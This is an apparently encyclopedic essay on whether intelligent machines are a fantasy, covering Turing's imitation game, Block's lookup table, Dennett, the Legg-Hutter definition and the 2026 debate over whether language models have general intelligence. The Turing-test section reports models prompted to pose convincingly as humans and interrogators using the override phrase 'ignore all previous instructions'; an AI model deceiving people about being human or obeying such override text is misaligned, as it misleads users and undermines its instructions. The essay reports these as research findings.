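# Is the Intelligent Machine a Fantasy? Machine Understanding, the AI Effect and Deference to Machines

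## What does it mean to call the intelligent machine a fantasy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a research field that began in the 1950s. The term now also covers the machines the field produced, above all chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether any of these machines is intelligent or understands the words it handles, and whether a machine ever could. The dispute is older than the field. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation.

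In September 2026 the magazine *Undark* asked five experts whether AI could ever match human intelligence. They were the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Anima Anandkumar, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, and Leon Bergen, who works in both linguistics and computer science. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, the Canadian education writer Downes (2026) reviewed the interviews and found that most of the five defaulted to the view that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. Bender said the difference lies in the way people attach meaning to words. Downes thought that none of the five gave much insight into what produces the difference, probably because they do not know. He himself thinks the two intelligences are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from their physical composition.

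Elsewhere, members of the same group disagree more sharply. Bergen is one of the four academics who argued in *Nature* that machines already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, dismissed "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Philosophers who discussed the *Nature* piece under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) were just as divided. One thought the answer had been yes for more than two years, another wrote "No, of course not", and a third called "human intelligence" an incoherent term.

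### Four claims under one word

In *The Fantasy of Conscious Machines*, the philosopher and physician Raymond Tallis argues against a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had shown signs of sentience. His target is machine consciousness, but he also treats talk of "artificial intelligence" as unintelligible. These are different complaints, and the word "fantasy" can cover at least four.

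Someone who calls the intelligent machine a fantasy may mean that no machine could ever be intelligent. This claim depends on what counts as a machine. Biology gives some reason to count animals, including humans, as machines, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reserves the word for things that people make rather than things that grow. The claim is then that nothing people make could be intelligent, whatever it is made of and however it works. One agreed case of a thinking artefact would refute this, but no list of failures could establish it, because the next machine might succeed. Establishing it would take an argument that living brains have something nobody can build.

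A narrower claim is that a computer cannot think just by running a program. According to notes in the MIT Open Learning Library, the philosopher John Searle distinguished the question of whether a machine can think from the question of whether a machine could think just by implementing a program. He answered yes to the first, since brains are machines and brains think, and no to the second. His objection would stand even if a program gave all the right answers, so test scores hardly bear on it, and it has to be assessed by arguing about what a program is and what meaning requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes "strong AI", the view that some artificial computation is thought, from "computationalism", the view that all thought is computation. Neither implies the other. A person could hold, for example, that humans think by computing but that no electronic computer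 does the right sort of computing.

Another claim is that present systems are not intelligent. This is an empirical claim about a particular time, so someone can believe it today and expect it to be false in two years. The relevant evidence is how the systems do on problems they could not have memorised, what kinds of mistake they make, and what goes on inside them when they get something right.

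Finally, a critic may mean that "intelligence" or "artificial intelligence" names no single thing, so nobody could build it or fail to build it. The evidence on this claim comes from the history of the words and from psychology, especially research on whether the abilities people call intelligent tend to occur together.

The claim about all machines implies the claims about programs and present systems, but not the reverse. The claim about words is hard to combine with the others, because if "intelligence" has no settled meaning, neither does "no machine is intelligent". A critic can avoid this problem by using a different word, as Bender does. She calls intelligence ill-defined and argues instead that language models handle the forms of language without the meaning.

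### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

A working definition of intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals flexibly across many kinds of situation. Whether intelligence requires anything more is part of the dispute. Understanding is grasping what words, facts or problems mean, rather than just producing correct responses. A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system.

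Consciousness, understanding and intelligence don't always occur together. A newborn with a fever feels ill, so it is conscious, but it understands nothing about infections and can't solve any problem to do with them. MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections by applying rules drawn from interviews with doctors, performed almost as well as expert doctors at that one task. Yet few people would say that it knew what a fever is, and fewer still that it felt anything. It also wasn't intelligent in the sense just given, because it could do nothing outside blood infections. A successor that could diagnose any illness, plan the treatment, negotiate with insurers and learn from its errors would be intelligent by the working definition, but it would still be an open question whether it understood the word "fever" or had experiences.

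The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the gap between the first two "competence without comprehension", and Jamaica Gleaner's *Is AI really 'intelligent'?* (2026) applies the phrase to today's chatbots. Philosophers also disagree about whether the gaps are real. Some deny that computers are intelligent because computers feel nothing. They seem to assume that a thought can be about something, a property philosophers call intentionality, only if the thinker has experiences. Descartes assumed roughly the opposite, and denied that animals feel because he believed they do not think.

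Behaviourism is the view that having a mental state is a matter of how a thing behaves or is disposed to behave. To believe that it is raining is to be ready to take an umbrella, to say "yes" if someone asks, and so on, with no further inner fact behind these dispositions. For a behaviourist, a machine with all the dispositions of an intelligent person is therefore intelligent. This view is easily confused with the much weaker idea that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. Chen and colleagues, in passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, point out that people judge whether others understand by their conduct and conversation, not by looking inside their heads. Some readers took this for behaviourism, but it commits Chen and colleagues only to the weaker idea. A hostile reply, Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*,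 draws the distinction well, separating the metaphysical question of what it would be for a machine to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how anyone could tell.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, whatever the system is made of. Pain, for instance, is whatever state typically results from bodily damage and causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Neurons can play that role, and in principle so can silicon. For functionalists, unlike behaviourists, inner organisation also matters. Two machines that give the same answers may differ in their mental states if one works the answers out and the other retrieves them from a store. A functionalist can therefore deny that a fluent chatbot understands anything, but has to name something missing in how it works, because on this view being made of chips doesn't rule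 out understanding.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the present argument is about one kind of machine, the large language model. This is a neural network, in effect a huge mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which its developers first train to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the machinery. In outline, an answer comes about like this:

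1. Software cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.
2. The model converts each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of values that encodes what the token might mean.
3. A stack of layers adjusts the vectors in the light of the surrounding text, through an operation called attention. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier, the animal features drop out.
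4. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the candidate to come next.
5. The software picks one, usually among the likelier, adds it to the text and runs the whole process again. A long answer takes thousands of rounds.

Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and computes probabilities for the next token at each point. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. To general surprise, models that had enough of this training could handle a vast range of tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them.

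In later stages, developers train the model to follow instructions, using examples of instructions and good responses, and then human raters' judgements of which outputs they prefer. They also train it on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, without needing anyone to supply worked solutions. The model writes out long working before answering, and it makes many attempts at the same problem. A program checks each result, for instance by comparing it with the known answer or by running the code, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so.

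The common remark that such a system "only predicts the next word" fairly describes the first stage of training and the way the system outputs every answer, but it describes the last stage poorly, because the target there is a right answer rather than a match with human writing. Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that we can infer little from a simple training objective about how complicated the system that meets it has become. This does not show that the system understands, but it does mean that we cannot rule out understanding from the objective alone.

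By December 2026 the best of these systems could converse on nearly any subject, write and repair complex software on their own, and work with images and sound. They had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Even sceptics accept much of this. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, lists achievements from prizewinning art to better weather forecasts. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus called some of the proofs very creative, but gave much of the credit to symbolic software connected to the model and described the model itself as a statistical machine.

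### Do the words name anything?

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. The four wanted to work on programming languages, computational complexity, artificial neurons, self-improving machines and more. They needed a name that would cover all these topics, attract the funder and separate their work from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. They offered as a "conjecture" that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender observes that calling this a conjecture spared them from defining intelligence or defending the idea.

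The term "AI" now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text, along with some that supposedly identify criminals by their faces. Bender objects that using one name for all of these suggests a single thing that can do them all, and so one that learns as flexibly as a person. She argues that definitions of AI fail because they rely either on a vague likeness to humans or on human "intelligence", a notion that she traces to race science and to the idea that a single number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. It is unclear whether a system counts as AI if it does something that only people used to do, or only if it can do anything that people can do. Other scholars' proposals tend to support her objection. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) treats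 AI as a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour, a definition that includes the abacus and the alarm clock.

The origin of the name proves little. Chemists named oxygen in the mistaken belief that it was the essential ingredient of acids, but the word still refers to oxygen. The objection that the term lumps different systems together is stronger. It still holds for protein predictors and face matchers, which share little beyond some components, but it is now somewhat weaker for language models. Bender describes the systems on her list as all separate and built for their purposes, but a single model now translates, summarises, writes code and, in many cases, takes in speech and pictures. Such a model is not yet as flexible as a person, but it is much closer to one system doing many jobs than anything the Dartmouth group had.

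Gopnik objects to the idea of "intelligence" itself. She holds that there are many intelligences and that they conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are growing and changing quickly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines. If so, no mind could have the most of every kind of intelligence, and it is a mistake to picture a single ladder with humans on one rung and machines climbing towards it.

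Psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether intelligence is one ability or many. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys their positions. Thurstone counted seven primary mental abilities, Guilford counted 120 and later 150, and Gardner thought the components were separate enough to be different intelligences. By contrast, Spearman found that people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at the others, a correlation he called the g-factor. Many now combine the two views, with g at the top of a hierarchy and specialised abilities below.

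The correlation is a weaker answer to Gopnik than it looks. It comes from comparing people with one another, whereas her trade-off is between a child's kind of mind and an adult's. It is also a fact about humans, and a machine may be brilliant at one task and incompetent at the next. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman capacity in some domains with subhuman performance in others, in combinations unlike those of any familiar animal.

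Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but deny that this matters, because people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. This answers the objection that a word needs an exact boundary to be usable, since "bald" has none and is still usable. But baldness varies only in degree, and Gopnik denies that intelligence is like that. A language model resembles a human in some respects and a calculator in others, so the two clear cases give little guidance on how to classify it.

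The four also assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, called this the important step, which seems right, since the view they set aside is the one at issue here. In the same thread, Daniel Story noticed that they also shift their standard. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require the ones that involve a body. Mitchell has described the same shift in common definitions of "AGI", which dropped physical tasks when robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs.

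### A definition without humans in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to define intelligence without referring to any species or particular skill. They condensed a collection of psychologists' definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed it mathematically.

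Their illustration is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are its observation, the money is its reward, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this mould. An agent's universal intelligence is then

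$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person at a keyboard.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which fixes the probability of each next observation and reward given the history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
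- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Suppose the coin game paid 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, always guessing "one head" is right half the time, so $V$ is 1/2. Always guessing "no heads" gives 1/4.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it.
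- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment ten bits more complex counts for about a thousandth as much.
- $\Sigma$ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon$ is the resulting score.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A bright candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58.

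The choice has its critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are above that level. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, a limitation that *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces to the halting problem. Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language or, strictly, the reference machine. Hutter himself examined this dependence with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Changing the reference machine changes the weights, which may reverse the ranking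 of two agents with different strengths.

One workable definition refutes the view that "intelligence" cannot mean anything definite. But the formula's dependence on weights partly supports Gopnik. When two agents are good at different things, their ranking depends on how much each thing counts, and someone has to decide that. The formula also does not measure what happens inside an agent. Two agents that would always act alike get the same score, even if only one understands what it is doing. Legg and Hutter intend this. They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which capacities produce it, including some that humans may not have.

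## Is intelligent behaviour enough to show intelligence?

In 1950 Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation, setting aside what goes on inside them, as Legg and Hutter later did for agents in general. The arguments made since 1950 count far more strongly against behaviourism than against the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence.

### The imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, for instance by saying he has long hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but typing that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often if a machine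 takes the man's place. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being, the task now known as the Turing test.

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think because he distrusted definitions. If the meaning of "machine" and "think" depends on common usage, then an opinion poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His replacement separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since the interrogator can neither see nor hear the players, and it allows questions on almost any subject. His examples ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply to the last comes after a 30-second pause and is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing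 the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine could lose because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very unlike what a person does. He thought this a very strong objection, but it only concerns machines that lose, so he counted success in a machine's favour without counting failure against it. He also set no pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted 70% comes from a separate forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

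Turing spent much of the paper answering objections, including one from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. But by the same standard nobody can be sure that other people think, and in practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination on a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the candidate agrees that it would scan but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the candidate replies that the phrase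 means a typical winter's day. If a machine could keep answering like this, Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", like a recording of someone reading a poem.

This argument works against a critic who demands certainty. It works less well against a critic whose belief that other people think is based partly on their being built like her, since that reason doesn't extend to machines. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

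Ada Lovelace raised another objection in a memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that she had seen no evidence to the contrary, and that machines constantly surprised him. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise anyone assume that whoever knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

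Turing's best answer comes near the end of his paper, where he proposes building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He wrote that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. This describes language models well, because their developers design the training but do not write the rules the finished model uses to answer.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. An essay in The New Atlantis, written before language models, complains that he asserts without argument that a machine that fools people must be thinking. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) offers a reading that makes this less of a fault. Turing had been content to use chess as the first trial of machine intelligence, but Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because it follows rules, and Turing's critics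 treated language as the hallmark of thought. On this reading, the imitation game is a thought experiment that adopts the critics' own standard. If a machine mastered language, they would have to either credit it with thought or explain why they had chosen the wrong hallmark.

### Machines that pass

Language models now pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments that they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at once for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. Some models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young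 person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others had little more than some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

The figures below show how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
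|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 had the same parameters with and without the persona, so its knowledge and reasoning ability were presumably much the same. Yet the persona doubled its score, and without it the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA. The score must therefore depend heavily on manner. Further evidence is that the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators wrote something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling them to ignore all previous instructions.

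Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants and the newer GPT-5, which also reached at least 50%. Machines did less well in an earlier online game with more than 1.5 million players, who talked to one partner for two minutes and recognised bots 60% of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because it had seen less Finnish text. They set no time limit and had GPT-5.2 write its own instructions for passing as a Finn. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. With so few games, judges could still prove right nearly two-thirds of the time over a longer series, so this is weaker evidence of a pass than the American experiments. In 23 exchanges a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human,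 but was right only twice.

Do machines that follow such instructions count? Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude any machine engineered specifically to pass, and quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education to produce a result fixed in advance. That excludes ELIZA's descendants, which for years won prizes in chatbot contests with scripted tricks. It less clearly excludes a language model, which learned to converse in general and was given the persona afterwards. Turing's own machine also pretended to some degree, since it made deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

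*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that models have passed only very simple versions of the test, in which humans do not perform well. This seems fair. An expert who spent a week asking the models to learn an unfamiliar game or defend a proof would find out more about their intelligence than someone who asked them about their weekend. (The expert might also identify a model because it knew too much.) The results do refute the claim that machines could not hold a fluent, responsive conversation, but we can learn little from them about flexible problem-solving.

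### Block's lookup table

Suppose that a machine could pass any test of conversation, with any judge. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it might still have no intelligence at all. His argument goes as follows:

1. Fix a length for the test, say one hour. There are only finitely many strings of characters that two people could type in that time.
2. Imagine that programmers go through all these strings and keep the ones that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, however odd the other party's remarks are.
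3. The machine stores these conversations in a lookup table. When the judge types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge responds, it finds one that begins with everything said so far, and so on for the hour.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, so it has the entire capacity that a behaviourist about conversation identifies with intelligence.
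5. But all it does is find entries. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, who worked them out beforehand. Block compared the machine's own intelligence to a toaster's.
6. So a capacity for intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the behaviour comes about.

Nobody could build such a machine. Take a conversation of only 1,000 characters, fewer than two hundred words, typed with 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

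$$27^{1000} = 10^{1000 \times \log_{10} 27} \approx 10^{1431}$$

while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even at one entry per atom, the universe would run out of room for strings of 56 characters, about the length of a short sentence. Most of the strings are gibberish, which the programmers would throw away, but this hardly helps. English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, which would leave about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, strings of readable text.

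Block thinks this is beside the point, because behaviourism is a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every coherent case, including cases that physics rules out. Suppose some law of nature prevented everyone except widows from wearing black. Black clothes would then be a perfect sign of widowhood, but being a widow would still consist in having lost a spouse. Similarly, passing the test might be a perfect sign of intelligence in our universe without being what intelligence is.

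A behaviourist can accept the conclusion and call the table intelligent. Our intuition that it isn't may come from picturing something like a filing cabinet, when the real table would be far larger than the universe, and perhaps our intuitions about something that large are unreliable. But the conclusion still seems hard to accept, since a bigger table has more entries but no new kind of process. The behaviourist could instead amend the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation in a system of manageable size. This excludes the table, but how much a machine stores is a fact about its inside, so the amended definition is no longer behaviourist.

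Block's objection is much less of a problem for those who treat behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, because they can appeal to the size of his lookup table. A machine that talks sensibly about anything and fits in a building must produce its replies from something incomparably smaller, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in language or in the things people talk about. Segersven and Henttonen make the related point that the objection from Block and Searle understates how much competence fluent interaction takes. They are right about real machines, but this does not answer Block's conceptual point. Nor does the compactness of a process establish how sophisticated it is. A language model cannot be Block's table, but it could still rely on many memorised fragments and shallow rules, and researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it does.

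### Treating the system as a believer

Dennett took behaviour very seriously without reducing each belief to a list of dispositions. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we calculate from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Few people can predict a chess program from its circuits or code, but anyone who plays well can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and expect it to take an undefended queen.

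Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He thought beliefs were more than a convenience, because the strategy picks out real patterns in behaviour that someone tracking only the system's particles would miss.

The intentional stance often works on chatbots. If a user mentions a nut allergy and then asks for a cake recipe, we can easily predict that the recipe will contain no almonds by supposing that the system believes the user is allergic and aims to help. The stance works less well when a model solves a hard problem and then fails at an easier one, because a rational agent with the relevant beliefs wouldn't do that. On Dennett's view, such lapses make it less accurate to attribute beliefs to the model, and there need be no sharp point at which doing so becomes false. But the stance would work perfectly on Block's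 table, so anyone who thinks the table has no beliefs must require more than successful prediction for belief.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than most in holding that sophisticated language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they put ChatGPT "on par with humans". They begin with plain descriptions of what it does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that these descriptions support others. If it answered correctly, it presumably knew the answer. If it knew the answer, it had a belief, and if it acted on the belief, it had an intention.

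Critics often say that a model is just a next-word predictor, or just matrix multiplication. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy, because a low-level description of a system doesn't show that a higher-level one is false. Other critics say that models lack something, such as a body or a connection between words and the world, and conclude that models cannot think. Cappelen and Dever call these arguments "Games of Lacks". They reply in each case that models have the feature or that thinking doesn't require it, often by comparing models with the diverse capacities of humans. They leave consciousness out, and they describe their approach as evidential rather than functionalist, so they need evidence that models have beliefs but not a theory of what a belief is.

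The whole argument then depends on the first description. An airport screen answers the question of which gate to go to, but nobody concludes that the screen knows anything. A chatbot differs because the user can also ask why, raise an objection, or describe a new case and ask what follows. This flexibility is real evidence that the chatbot knows something. But a critic who doubts that it does will also doubt that it "answers" in more than the airport screen's sense, and the ordinary use of the word can't settle whether the critic is right.

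### General intelligence as the best explanation

Chen and three colleagues argue in *Nature* from a wider range of behaviour. They use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. They conclude that we should credit models with general intelligence because models now show the signs that lead us to credit other people with it.

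They look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, roughly the level of the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the four do not require because very few people achieve it. They say the leading models meet the first two levels.

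A good deal of their case consists in denying that various human traits are necessary:

- **Embodiment.** People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.
- **Autonomy.** Models generally act only when someone gives them a task. But an oracle that answered every question correctly, and never spoke unless asked, would still be intelligent.
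- **Learning efficiency.** Children learn from far fewer examples than models need. But a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a year.

The first answer succeeds against anyone who thinks that intelligence requires limbs. But Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that many who stress the body mean that an intelligent being must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did that all his life. However, software can get feedback without a body. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault is adapting to its surroundings, even though they are digital.

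Conner objected that a generally intelligent system might need autonomy because it might have to form new goals in new situations, and that the oracle comparison doesn't show otherwise. But our working definition of intelligence covers reaching goals, not choosing them, and a person who only ever carried out other people's projects could do so brilliantly. A system does need to set itself subgoals when a plan fails, and coding agents do that routinely.

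The chess comparison is the weakest of the three. It shows only that the time two players took to reach the same skill doesn't change how skilled they are. But dealing with an unfamiliar situation depends partly on learning from little experience, and if one player needed a thousand times as many games as another, we would expect that player to do worse at a new game. Learning efficiency is therefore part of the dispute. The gap in efficiency between people and models is smaller than the volume of training text suggests, since a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but such learning usually doesn't last beyond the conversation.

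*Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the question in the *Nature* title with yes in one sense and no in another. General intelligence is one possible explanation of the models' successes. Another is that they have a very large number of separate skills, each learned from plentiful examples. The two explanations make different predictions about problems unlike anything in the training data, where a general ability should still work and separate skills should fail. Success on such problems therefore helps to decide between the explanations, while high marks in another examination do little.

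### Does it matter how the machine was built?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection at Daily Nous. He used the lookup table to show that outputs alone never establish intelligence, but he thinks we may still infer it in other people by starting from our own case. We credit them with intelligence when we have reason to believe that they do something like what we do, in a similar way, and knowing that someone has a normal human brain is part of that reason. Maudlin compares this to judging fruit in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

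Maudlin is right that an inference should take account of everything we know, and that it isn't prejudice to treat a computer differently from a person. But knowing how something was made weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Developers train language models on human writing, so we should expect them to sound like people whether or not they think. A friendly chat therefore loses most of its value as evidence of intelligence, and the Turing test loses much of its value. Training on human writing does much less to explain a correct proof of something nobody had proved before, because there was no such proof to imitate.

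Maudlin also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's table shows that a system with good outputs could lack intelligence, but not that any particular system does. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could change his mind, he said no. Better performance by the models therefore could not weaken his objection, but evidence that they produce their answers in ways relevantly like ours could.

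Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, arguing that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two equal black boxes when only the human mind is one. He says we know how models work because people built them to optimise token prediction, and that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to understanding or intelligence. On his view, establishing machine intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

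If behaviour shows intelligence only when no mechanism explains it, no model's behaviour could show intelligence, because a mechanism produces everything a model does. Presumably a mechanism also produces everything we do. If neuroscientists trace every word of a conversation to the firing of neurons, they will not have shown that the speakers weren't thinking. An account of the mechanism and an account in terms of thought can both be true, just as a chess program both switches transistors and defends its king. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise hold that people who call models "just next-token predictors" need a further argument for denying them cognition.

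Vannacci's letter also overstates what anyone knows. Developers know the training procedure and can read every parameter, but that usually doesn't show them how the model reached a given answer. Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful." Turing described the thinking behind such objections in a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes. He wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing when we can explain and predict what it does.

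### Benchmarks and later results

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence itself in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of another reply in *Nature*. They argue that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, cover narrow skills under tidy conditions, and that developers increasingly train models on the tests or on very similar material. As a result, they say, the scores overstate how well models will do when conditions change. They mention medical models that answered accurately even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after slight changes to the questions.

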